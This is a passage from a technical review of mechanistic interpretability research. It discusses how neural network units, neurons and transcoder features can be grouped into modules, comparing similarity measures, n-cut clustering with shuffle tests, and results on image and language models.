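In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to find what share of neurons other models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, or dense, models tested, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

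inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the Goodfire model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has one that works on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them. This is still a small share, but the original 7.8% makes the model look sparser than it is.

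The router may also make neurons look more specialised. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons were unusually selective on the tokens that the router sends them. When the researchers grouped the same tokens by *k*-means instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the effect therefore came from sorting the tokens into groups. The researchers have not repeated this check on Goodfire's model.

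Counts of 200 and 286,000 can both be right because they measure different things. For the smaller count, Arora and colleagues measured one choice between two verb forms and held the other neurons at their average activity. The larger count required the whole prediction to stay nearly as good on ordinary text with the other neurons set to zero. A small group can determine whether a verb is singular while many other neurons help to select the verb. The total also doesn't show how the neurons divide into groups, since 286,000 neurons could form thousands of small groups or a few very large ones.

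Small groups of neurons seem to leave much unexplained. Shilov and colleagues' communities of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline, though their search may have missed others. Factual knowledge is even harder to trace to a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can interpret them, but a search for one compact group per fact would probably fail.

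### Splitting one neuron's activity into clusters

In an October 2026 paper comparing neurons and transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 public transcoders for features whose incoming and outgoing weights both closely match those of one neuron. These "neuron features" were rare in early layers but accounted for over half of all feature activity in late ones. Transcoders in late layers therefore largely reproduce the neurons they were meant to replace, which leaves a narrower role for learned features.

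Many of the other features depend on chance during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Two transcoders with a million features each had only about 22,000 in common, roughly the number of neuron poles in the layer (20,480). About half of the shared features were neuron features. With one of the two training methods, most other features also stayed noticeably close to their random starting weights.

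Transcoders capture some narrow concepts that neurons miss. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the feature and the neuron that best detected each phrase, then looked at the text that most activated each one. The feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time and the neuron almost never. The neurons had scored well in the detection test, which shows that a neuron can help predict a concept without representing it.

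A neuron's weaker activations were harder to interpret than those of a transcoder feature. For example, neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is active when the model translates the Russian word for "red", but it also responds to "transparent", "display", "visible" and "redirect". Two other neurons that are active on the same Russian word are not specific to red either. One responds to words for colours in general, and the other to words that sound like "red", such as "ted" and "teddy".

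Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the neuron's strong activations so that similar ones lay close together, and the different uses formed separate clusters. Two transcoder features picked out the cases of "red". The outgoing weights of one were close to a weighted sum of four neurons' weights, including those of neuron 5039 and the colour neuron. The match was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The concept therefore seems to correspond to a combination of neurons that each have other functions too, as in the network with three features and two units.

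They then tried a simpler method on 50 randomly chosen neurons. For each neuron, they used *k*-means to sort its activity into 16 clusters by the activity of the other neurons in the layer. A language model was given examples from two clusters and had to assign a new example to one of them. It was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This matched the best transcoder result, although *k*-means required no feature training.

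This lets researchers cluster a neuron's uses before they cluster neurons. But *k*-means returns 16 clusters whether a neuron has one function or twenty. A neuron that responds only to ships could yield separate clusters for ferries and warships, which a judge would easily tell apart. To show that two clusters are separate functions, researchers would have to suppress the neuron in one set of cases and check that the other function still works. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not run this test.

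### Overlapping groups and groups of features

Another remedy is to let a unit belong to several groups. Shilov and colleagues recommend extending their method this way, because dividing neurons into disjoint groups can place a shared neuron in only one of the groups it works with. Researchers who map the fly brain already divide a neuron's weight among several regions.

Allowing groups to overlap doesn't by itself solve the example with two units. Recipes and football each use both units and differ only in the sign of the second, so their groups would have identical members. If the investigator first separates each unit's positive and negative poles, French uses the positive pole of the first unit, recipes use its negative pole and the positive pole of the second, and football uses the negative poles of both. The three groups are then distinct, though recipes and football still share the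 negative pole of the first unit.

Sharing units between groups makes the groups harder to test. Suppose an investigator removes the recipe group by zeroing the first unit whenever it is negative and the second whenever it is positive. The recipe score falls to zero, but the football score also drops to 0.75. Some damage to other functions is therefore unavoidable, and the investigator has to judge whether the intended function is damaged much more than the others. Sharing also makes the groups harder to find, because the ordinary modularity score assumes that each unit belongs to one group, and a program with more freedom to assign units can find more groups that look good by chance.

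Clustering learned features avoids the problem in the example if the dictionary contains exactly the right three features, because each can then go into its own group. A real dictionary may not contain them. If a feature disappears when researchers retrain the transcoder with different starting values, any group built around it may disappear too. Keeping only features that recur would help, but in late layers many of those features simply reproduce individual neurons. A feature with a single meaning can also serve several functions. For example, the concept "red" may help with both translating a word and describing a car. Features, like neurons, may therefore need overlapping groups.

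The case against learned features is weaker for some methods and layers. With their second training method, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a substantial number of recurring features that did not match neurons and that they have not yet identified. Their comparison of training runs also covers only layer 22 of one model. In early layers, where few features match a neuron, it is still unclear whether transcoder features are stable parts of the model or mostly products of the transcoder's training.

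## Choosing a measure of similarity when units have no shape

Ching and colleagues compared fly neurons by how much of their skeletons lay close together. An MLP neuron has no skeleton, and its number within its layer is only a label. If an engineer swapped neurons 5 and 9, moving each one's weights along with it, the layer would add up the same contributions in a different order and produce the same output. To cluster such units, researchers have to compare something else:

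- incoming weights, which determine what a unit responds to;
- outgoing weights, which determine what it passes on;
- activations on a sample of inputs;
- gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly, such as the output when a unit's activation rises;
- effects on the loss, the network's prediction error.

Two units have upstream similarity if the same things drive them, judged by their inputs, incoming weights or activations. They have downstream similarity if they affect later layers and the output in the same way. A pair can have either kind without the other.

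### Three misleading pairs

Suppose a network has two inputs, one output, and ReLU units, the common kind that turns negative sums into zero. One unit has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 3. If both inputs are 1, its activation is 3 and it adds 9 to the output. Another unit has incoming weights (10, 20) and outgoing weight 0.3, so its activation is 30 and it also adds 9. The two units add the same amount on every input, because the second unit's activation is always ten times the first's and its outgoing weight is a tenth as large.

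The straight-line distance between their incoming weights is nevertheless 20.1. A unit with incoming weights (2, 1) is only 1.4 away from the first, though it responds more to the first input than to the second. Cosine similarity avoids this mistake by comparing the directions of two lists and ignoring their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

It is 1 for (1, 2) and (10, 20), and 0.8 for (1, 2) and (2, 1).

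Cosine similarity doesn't help with two units that have the same incoming weights, (1, 2), but outgoing weights of +1 and −1. Their activations are identical on every input, so they are perfectly correlated, but one raises the output by as much as the other lowers it. A removal test can also be misleading for such a pair. If both inputs are 1, the units add 3 and −3 to the output, so removing either one changes the output by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

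Two units can also affect the output in the same way even though their activations vary independently. Suppose one unit has incoming weights (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and both have an outgoing weight of 1. Their activations are independent if the two inputs are.

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Cosine, incoming | Cosine, outgoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (10, 20) | 3 and 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
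| (1, 2) and (1, 2) | 1 and −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |

In models whose neurons have two lists of incoming weights, researchers also have to choose which list to compare. The choice matters because, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports, the two lists point in nearly unrelated directions in most neurons.

The activation of these neurons is σ(*g*)*u*, so reversing the sign of every weight used to compute *u* reverses the activation, and reversing the outgoing weights as well restores the neuron's original effect. Two neurons can therefore do the same thing with opposite outgoing weights. To compare what such neurons do, researchers have to multiply the outgoing weights by the activation, or treat each neuron's positive and negative poles as separate units.

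### Upstream and downstream groups in small networks

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether upstream and downstream similarity produce different groups. They used two measures of each kind. In the formulas below, *h*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, *x* the input, *y* the output and *L* the loss. The sums run over *K* test images, indexed by *k*.

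The simplest upstream measure is covariance, which is large if the activations of two units rise and fall together:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k}\big(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\big)\big(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\big)\right|.$$

The other upstream measure, input sensitivity, is large if changing the same pixels changes both activations:

$$S^{\text{i-sens}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\sum_{d}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_d}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_d}\right|,$$

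where *d* numbers the pixels. Output sensitivity is the downstream counterpart. It is large if changing either activation changes the same outputs, numbered *o*:

$$S^{\text{o-sens}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\sum_{o}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right|.$$

The last measure uses the second derivative of the loss, also called the Hessian:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|.$$

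The mixed second derivative of the loss with respect to two activations measures whether the benefit of raising one depends on the other. If the loss is (*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1)², this derivative is 2, because raising *h*₁ helps only while the two activations sum to less than 1. If the loss is (*h*₁ − 1)² + (*h*₂ − 1)², the derivative is 0, because each unit has its own target.

Lange and colleagues used each measure as it stands and in a normalised version,

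$$\hat S_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{\max\big(\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}},\,\varepsilon\big)},$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Normalisation solves the rescaling problem. The unit with incoming weights (10, 20) has ten times the covariance with any third unit that its equivalent with (1, 2) has, and dividing by the square root removes the factor of ten. Without this step, somebody could change the groups by rescaling units, even though the network would still compute the same thing.

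The absolute values in the formulas discard the signs of the weights, so the pair with outgoing weights +1 and −1 counts as perfectly alike on the normalised downstream measures too. A group found this way may therefore contain units that have opposite effects.

The team trained 270 networks on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks differed in their random starting weights and in their regularisation, which covers methods that stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. The team varied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and two penalties on large weights. They discarded the 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, leaving 249, and ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks with random weights.

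Lange and colleagues treated each layer as a graph whose links are similarities and searched for the division into groups with the highest *Q*. A group within one layer can then raise *Q*, which it can't do in a graph of connections. However, the standard formula defines chance as links placed at random, and they say it is not obvious that this suits similarities. The doubt is reasonable, because if unit *a* closely resembles *b* and *b* closely resembles *c*, then *a* and *c* can't be very different.

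They found that the two upstream measures usually agreed about which units belong together, as did the two downstream measures, but the upstream measures agreed little with the downstream ones. They had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results. Normalising the scores made little difference on average, though it mattered more for the downstream measures under strong weight penalties.

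Two groupings might differ only because many divisions score almost equally well and the program happened to find different ones. The published version of the paper addresses this by taking the groups from one measure and computing their *Q* with the similarities from another. This test confirmed the split, which Lange and colleagues also found in networks with 256 units per layer and in networks with five hidden layers.

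The untrained networks also had the split, and training them to recognise digits slightly reduced it, so the networks did not learn to separate the two kinds of similarity. A split before training is expected from the formulas, because output sensitivity in the last hidden layer depends only on the outgoing weights, which start as random numbers unrelated to the incoming weights. Much of the agreement between the downstream measures was also there before training, so that part can't be evidence of a learned function. The agreement between the upstream measures appeared only with training.

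These networks are tiny by current standards, and digit recognition may not divide into distinct subtasks that a network could separate. Lange and colleagues think the two kinds of similarity may agree better in larger models trained on more structured tasks.

One experiment suggests that training units to have similar activations can also strengthen the connections between them. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a small image network trained on MNIST with an extra objective that made the activations of units preferring the same digit more alike. Compared with a network of similar accuracy, this one had less overlap between the pathways for different digits, and units that preferred the same digit connected more strongly to one another. Because the researchers defined the groups by digit and built them into the training, the result doesn't show that ordinary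 training has the same effect, or that clustering would find the groups without the labels.

### High scores from redundant units

Dropout raised *Q* more than either weight penalty did, especially with the upstream measures. Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower *Q* by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, so the increase came from greater similarity within groups relative to similarity between them. Lange and colleagues attribute this to dropout turning units into near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy can still supply the information when the original is switched off.

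Copying alone raises the score. For example, suppose a layer has two pairs of units, with a similarity of 0.6 within each pair and 0.2 between units of different pairs. The two links within pairs have a total weight of 1.2, and the four links between pairs have a total of 0.8. The links within pairs therefore have 0.6 of the total weight, compared with 0.5 expected by chance, so *Q* is 0.1. If the members of each pair become exact copies, with a similarity of 1, *Q* rises to 0.21, even though the network has the same two groups and no new abilities.

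A high *Q* computed from similarities can therefore mean that a layer contains redundant copies of units. Two identical units cluster well whether they carry out a whole function or a small part of one. Redundancy also makes removing units one at a time misleading, because a copy may take over. Near-copies therefore have to be removed together.

In the wider networks, dropout raised *Q* much less relative to the other kinds of regularisation. In the deeper networks, it affected upstream measures most in early layers and downstream measures most in late layers, which is further evidence that upstream and downstream measures capture different things.

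The number of groups is also a weak guide to what a network has learned. The program rarely found more than six groups in a layer of 64 units, and it found about as many in untrained networks as in trained ones. Lange and colleagues suspect that the number depends more on the digit images than on the training.

### Comparing incoming and outgoing weights together

Researchers can require units to be alike in both their incoming and outgoing connections. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, recorded which units in the layers before and after each unit connect to it, counting a connection only if the size of its weight passed a threshold. They then looked for groups whose members have the same probability of connecting to each of those neighbouring units. They call these groups communities, although the members are grouped by similar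 wiring.

They tested the program on a problem with a known answer. They generated data from three small, unconnected networks, merged it, and trained a single network with 45 hidden units on it. The program separated the trained network into three independent parts. It did nearly as well when they added up to seven bundles of connections between the original networks, but failed with eight or more. This is good evidence that the method can find independent parts where they exist. The test is fairly easy, though, because units in independent parts differ in both their inputs and their outputs, so upstream and downstream similarity should agree.

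The same study shows when a high *Q* might be informative. The team trained 300 networks on data with three independent parts and computed *Q* from the number of neighbours that units share. At one typical setting, *Q* had a correlation of −0.58 with error on new data, so networks that divided more cleanly tended to predict better. The correlation was −0.03 for networks trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities, which have no such clean division.

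Because the program used only the size of each weight, it would have put the units with outgoing weights +1 and −1 in the same group. A year later, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, recorded positive and negative connections separately, which keeps these two apart. They also measured what drives each group and what it affects. For the inputs, they replaced one input with its average value and measured how much the group's activations changed. For the outputs, they replaced the activations of the whole group with their averages and measured the change in each output:

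$$v^{\text{out}}_{cj} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\big(y_j^{(k)} - z_j^{(k)}\big)^2}.$$

Here *c* is the group, *n* the number of examples, *y*ⱼ the normal value of output *j*, and *z*ⱼ its value after the replacement. The formula gives the size of a group's effect but not its direction.

Thresholds bring back the rescaling problem in ReLU networks. With a threshold of 0.6, an outgoing weight of 3 counts as a connection and one of 0.3 doesn't, even if the two units are equivalent. Watanabe and colleagues avoided this problem because their units use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying a sigmoid unit's incoming weights by ten changes the shape of its response, which rescaling the outgoing weights can't undo.

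Sigmoid units have a different equivalence. If every incoming and outgoing weight of a unit changes sign, its contribution changes only by a constant, which the next layer can absorb. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) describes each unit by its correlations with every input and output, and treats two units as having the same role if their correlations are equal or exactly opposite. This is sensible for sigmoids but would be a mistake for ReLUs, because reversing the signs of a ReLU's incoming weights (without a constant term) makes it active only on inputs where it was previously inactive.

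A unit's correlation with an output doesn't measure its effect on that output. The units with outgoing weights +1 and −1 have identical activations, so they correlate identically with everything, including the output that they push in opposite directions. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero can also correlate strongly with an output that it doesn't affect. In Watanabe's digit network, each list has 196 correlations with pixels and only ten with outputs, so the pixels can easily outweigh the outputs when units are compared.

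Even so, this analysis gives a realistic example of units with different inputs and similar outputs. Watanabe trained a network to predict the prices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months. The network's three main clusters had similar correlations with the three predictions, but one relied heavily on prices from the same season in earlier years and another hardly used seasonal information. If Watanabe had compared only the output correlations, the clusters would have looked much the same.

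### Evidence from language models

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no study that clusters a language model's units once by upstream similarity and once by downstream similarity, then compares the groups. The closest evidence, on single features from sparse autoencoders, shows that what activates a feature is often a poor guide to what the feature does. The two clusterings are therefore likely to differ in a language model as well.

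Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined 100 features per layer in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For each feature they listed the 20 tokens that its outgoing weights most directly promote. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that occur on those tokens. The output score measures how much the model favours those tokens when researchers amplify the feature. A layer-8 feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while a layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high mainly in early layers and output scores in late ones.

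The middle layers scored low on both. Features there may have functions with no simple connection to particular words, which these scores would miss. Arad and colleagues also didn't compare pairs of features, so they can't say how often two features with the same triggers have different effects.

The relation between a feature's two sides also depends on the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights to identify features that recognise a coherent set of input tokens and features that promote a coherent set of output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the input kind was common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. The output kind was almost absent at the start and made up more than half of the features at the end. In Gemma 2, the two kinds followed patterns similar to each other across the layers. Liu and Deng attribute this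 partly to Gemma 2 using the same numbers to represent a token when reading it and when predicting it.

This is compatible with Arad and colleagues' finding for Gemma 2. Liu and Deng compared weights, while Arad and colleagues looked at the text that activates a feature and the effect of amplifying it. Even if a feature's weights point to the same words on both sides, the feature may not strongly affect those words, because later layers can change what it adds or not use it.

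The relation between a neuron's input and output weights also changes with depth. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* compares each neuron's outgoing weights with the incoming weights that produce *u*. Their median cosine similarity is positive and highest in the early-middle layers, then drops below zero. Two neurons in different layers could therefore read similar information from the residual stream and write opposite things back. These comparisons are possible in transformers because every layer reads from and writes to the same stream, whereas in Lange and colleagues' networks the weights of different layers refer to different units.

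Downstream similarity is harder to measure in a language model than in a digit classifier because one feature can have different effects in different texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. A feature's effects rarely followed a single pattern. They varied most for features involved in tasks such as copying an earlier word, where the right output depends on the text. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in had more orderly effects, though these usually varied in several ways too.

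Averaging over texts can hide such differences. Suppose feature A promotes "cat" in one text and "dog" in another, while feature B promotes "dog" in the first and "cat" in the second. Their average effects are identical, even though they never promote the same word in the same text. Output sensitivity avoids this problem by multiplying the effects within each text before averaging, which gives A and B a similarity of 0.

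Comparing units by the concepts they represent has the same limitation as comparing them by their activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which compares concepts in image models, gives the example of a unit for zebra stripes and a unit for the stripes of a boarfish. The two represent similar concepts, but a model that has to tell the animals apart can't use one unit in place of the other.

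Comparing activations requires running the model on a lot of text, and the groups may change with the text. Comparing weights requires no text. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), for example, matches features between layers by the cosine similarity of their outgoing weights. But weight similarity can't simply replace activation similarity. *DOCS* (2025) compares whole layers of a language model with 9 billion weights and finds patterns in the weights that don't show up in the activations.

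### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which units respond to the same things? | Correlation of activations | Groups units with opposite effects |
| Which units push the output the same way? | Output sensitivity with the sign kept | Groups units that are active in unrelated situations |
| Which units are near-copies? | Incoming and outgoing weights together, allowing for rescaling and changes of sign | Misses units that do the same job with different weights |
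| Which units' contributions to a task depend on each other? | Second derivative of the loss | Depends on the task and the examples |

Downstream similarity is the better starting point for finding functional modules, because the definition of a module depends on what changes when someone removes its units. But output sensitivity measures what would happen if a unit's activation rose, even where the unit is silent. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying each unit's activation by its effect on the output, then looking for units that contribute to the same predictions. None of the measures in the table is designed to find the successive steps of one function. Finding those steps also requires information about how the units connect.

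## Clustering by weights and comparing the result with chance

Researchers can also cluster a network by its connections, without running it on any data. They treat the weights like synapses and look for communities. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) worked out a procedure for this in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, and several later studies have adapted it.

### Scoring a cut

Filan and colleagues use neurons as nodes and absolute weights as links, and they include the input pixels and the outputs. They score a division into *k* groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

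$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here *W*(*X*ᵢ, *X̄*ᵢ) is the total weight of the links that leave group *i*, and vol(*X*ᵢ) is the total link weight of its members, which counts links inside the group twice. Each fraction is the share of a group's link weight that leads out of it, so a low n-cut means the groups are well separated.

In the earlier example of two trios joined by one friendship, each trio has seven link ends, six from its three internal links and one from the link to the other trio. The n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. If one of the two friends who link the trios moves to the other group, two of the four link ends in the remaining pair lead out, as do two of the ten in the group of four. The n-cut rises to 2/4 + 2/10, or 0.7.

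Dividing the n-cut by *k* gives the average share of link weight that leaves a group, which is 0.14 for the two trios. This share is easier to interpret than the n-cut, but it isn't corrected for chance. If links were random and the groups equal in size, about three quarters of a group's link weight would leave it when there are four groups, and about eleven twelfths when there are twelve.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical in a large graph, so the team used spectral clustering, which finds a division with a low n-cut. It gives each neuron *k* coordinates, calculated from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, so that strongly linked neurons tend to lie close together. Then *k*-means sorts the neurons into groups using these coordinates.

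The n-cut has the rescaling problem described earlier, because rescaling a ReLU neuron can change it without changing what the network computes. Filan and colleagues normalised the weights when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, but for ordinary networks they used the trained weights without normalising them.

### The shuffle test

As a null model, the team makes many copies of the network with the weights shuffled within each layer, and clusters each copy in the same way. If the real network has a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy, its division probably reflects more than the mix of large and small weights.

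*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reported the group's first results. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). After the main training, the researchers removed small weights from each network in stages until 90% of its weights were gone. They then divided its neurons into four groups and compared the result with 320 shuffled copies of the network. The last two columns of the table give the average share of link weight that leaves a group.

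| Data | Dropout | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Share, trained | Share, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 47% | 50% |
| MNIST | no | 7 of 10 | 50% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 of 10 | 52% | 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 43% | 50% |
| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 46% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 of 10 | 46% | 50% |

The weak result for CIFAR-10 therefore applies only to training without dropout. Five of the ten networks trained that way divided less cleanly than all of their own shuffled versions. Low accuracy can't explain the weak result, since accuracy was about 42% with or without dropout. Dropout seems to create near-copies of units, which may account for some of its effect.

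Even among the networks that passed, 43% of a group's link weight leads out of it in the best case, and the researchers call the networks "rather monolithic". The result also depends on the number of groups. It held with 7 and 10 groups, but with two, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network beat all its shuffles.

Shuffling a whole layer also destroys differences between neurons in total link weight, so a trained network might have a lower n-cut than its shuffles partly because some of its neurons have much stronger links than others. The choice of random graph mattered similarly for two-way connections in the fly brain. Filan and colleagues ran a stricter test on some pruned networks by shuffling the surviving weights only among the surviving connections, which preserves each neuron's number of links. The real networks still had lower n-cuts, though by a smaller margin.

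### What makes a network divide cleanly

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks learned nothing and divided no better than their shuffles. With 3,000 images and no dropout, they memorised every label, and all ten divided better than their shuffles. Their n-cut with twelve groups was 0.41 below the average shuffle, compared with 0.30 for similar networks trained on real digits. So training doesn't always produce clusters, but memorising noise can produce them as readily as learning to classify digits. Since memorising noise has no meaningful subtasks, a low n-cut by itself doesn't show that a network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

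Another experiment used images of two digits side by side. The network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. The n-cut of the pruned networks was 0.72 below that of the shuffles, compared with 0.11 below when both halves showed the same digit. With clothing instead of digits, the two gaps were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35. Separable tasks seem to encourage clusters, but not reliably enough to infer a task's structure from them.

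Penalties on large weights had irregular effects. Pruned digit networks trained with an L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 10.1, compared with 2.7 for their shuffled versions. With an L2 penalty, the n-cut was sometimes close to zero because a few neurons were almost cut off from the rest. The team reasonably discarded those networks and trained new ones, but the near-zero scores show that a trivial division can produce an extremely good n-cut.

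### Larger image models

The results are less consistent for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Here each node is a channel, the output of one filter across the image. None of 40 small pruned convolutional networks beat all 50 of its shuffles. VGG networks, which are larger and were trained on CIFAR-10, usually passed this test after pruning if they were trained with dropout, and almost never otherwise.

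Filan and colleagues then tested six published models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each model divided more cleanly than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but the difference was often tiny. In ResNet-50, for example, 34.4% of link weight left the average group, compared with 34.9% in the shuffles. A gap this small can pass the test because the shuffles of a large network hardly differ from one another. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than the number of shuffles that divide less cleanly than the network.

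Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) applied the test to a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang clustered each MLP block separately into twelve groups and measured how far its n-cut fell below that of the shuffled versions. The average gap was 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 after pruning 70% of the weights, and 1.03 after pruning 90%. Much of the increase came from the pattern of missing weights. When the shuffles preserved that pattern, the gap at 70% pruning was 0.33.

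Zhang also checked whether the more modular weights came with simpler computation. For each of 100 image classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang searched for a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class while all other nodes stayed at their average values. These sets took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and 15.8% in the pruned ones, and the sets for different classes overlapped as much after pruning as before. Pruning had therefore not made the decisions any easier to separate, although it had made the weights much easier to divide. The sets seem to contain what each class depends on. In a model pruned without retraining, restoring the missing weights inside a class's own set undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

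### Testing the clusters for specialised functions

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters themselves. They divided image networks into 16 or 32 clusters and split each cluster by layer, because neurons in different layers tend to represent different things. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, using two kinds of measure:

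- **Importance** is how much the network's accuracy falls when the researchers remove the group.
- **Coherence** is how far the group's neurons deal with the same thing. One version measures how unevenly the removal damages different classes. Another uses an image designed to excite the group as strongly as possible and measures how strongly the whole group responds.

If *x* is a group's score and μ the average score of its random groups, the effect measure is

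$$e = \frac{2x}{x+\mu}.$$

It is 1 when the group's score equals that of the random groups, and 1.2 when the group's score is 1.5 times theirs. The table gives the averages for clusters based on the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Importance | Coherence by class | Coherence by image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
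| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | not tested |

In three of the five networks, the typical group mattered less than a random one. But Hod and colleagues found that more groups than expected ranked near the top for importance, so clustering found some unusually important groups along with many unremarkable ones. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues describe such networks as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". Filan more carefully notes that not all of the groups are important and coherent.

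The groups did not specialise in classes. Removing one usually reduced performance more evenly across classes than removing a random group did, perhaps because the groups detect shapes or textures that many classes share. The better scores for coherence by image fit that explanation, but they are partly a result of the method. Neurons in the same cluster and layer have no links to each other, so they are usually grouped because they link strongly to the same neurons in neighbouring layers. An image that excites one of them is therefore likely to excite the others.

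Hod and colleagues also clustered neurons by how strongly their activations correlated. For the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, this raised coherence by image from 0.87 to 1.33. The score is even less surprising here, because the neurons were grouped by how much they respond together. In most other respects the two ways of clustering gave similar results, which is encouraging for a method that uses only the weights. The researchers recommend it for choosing groups to study more closely, since none of their measures identifies what a group does.

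### Networks trained to have modules

Researchers can train networks to divide into clusters better than ordinary networks do. Filan and colleagues did this by changing only the initial weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others, then trained and pruned the network as usual. On MNIST, the network's n-cut was 5.8, against 9.2 for its shuffled versions, and it was no less accurate. The tags were unrelated to the digits, so a network can easily pass the shuffle test with clusters that began as an arbitrary choice. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

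Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, took an idea from the brain, where long connections cost energy and space. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each artificial neuron a position and charges for the length of its connections. Apart from a small charge for each neuron's constant term, the training objective is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

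where ℓ_pred is the ordinary prediction error, *d*ᵢⱼ the distance between two connected neurons, *w*ᵢⱼ the weight between them and λ the strength of the charge. From time to time the program also swaps two neurons within a layer if this shortens their connections. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

The modules can be easy to see. A network that had to calculate two formulas, each from a different pair of inputs, separated into two unconnected parts. Performance fell slightly on some tasks and substantially on others. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, while the error on one formula rose about tenfold but remained low.

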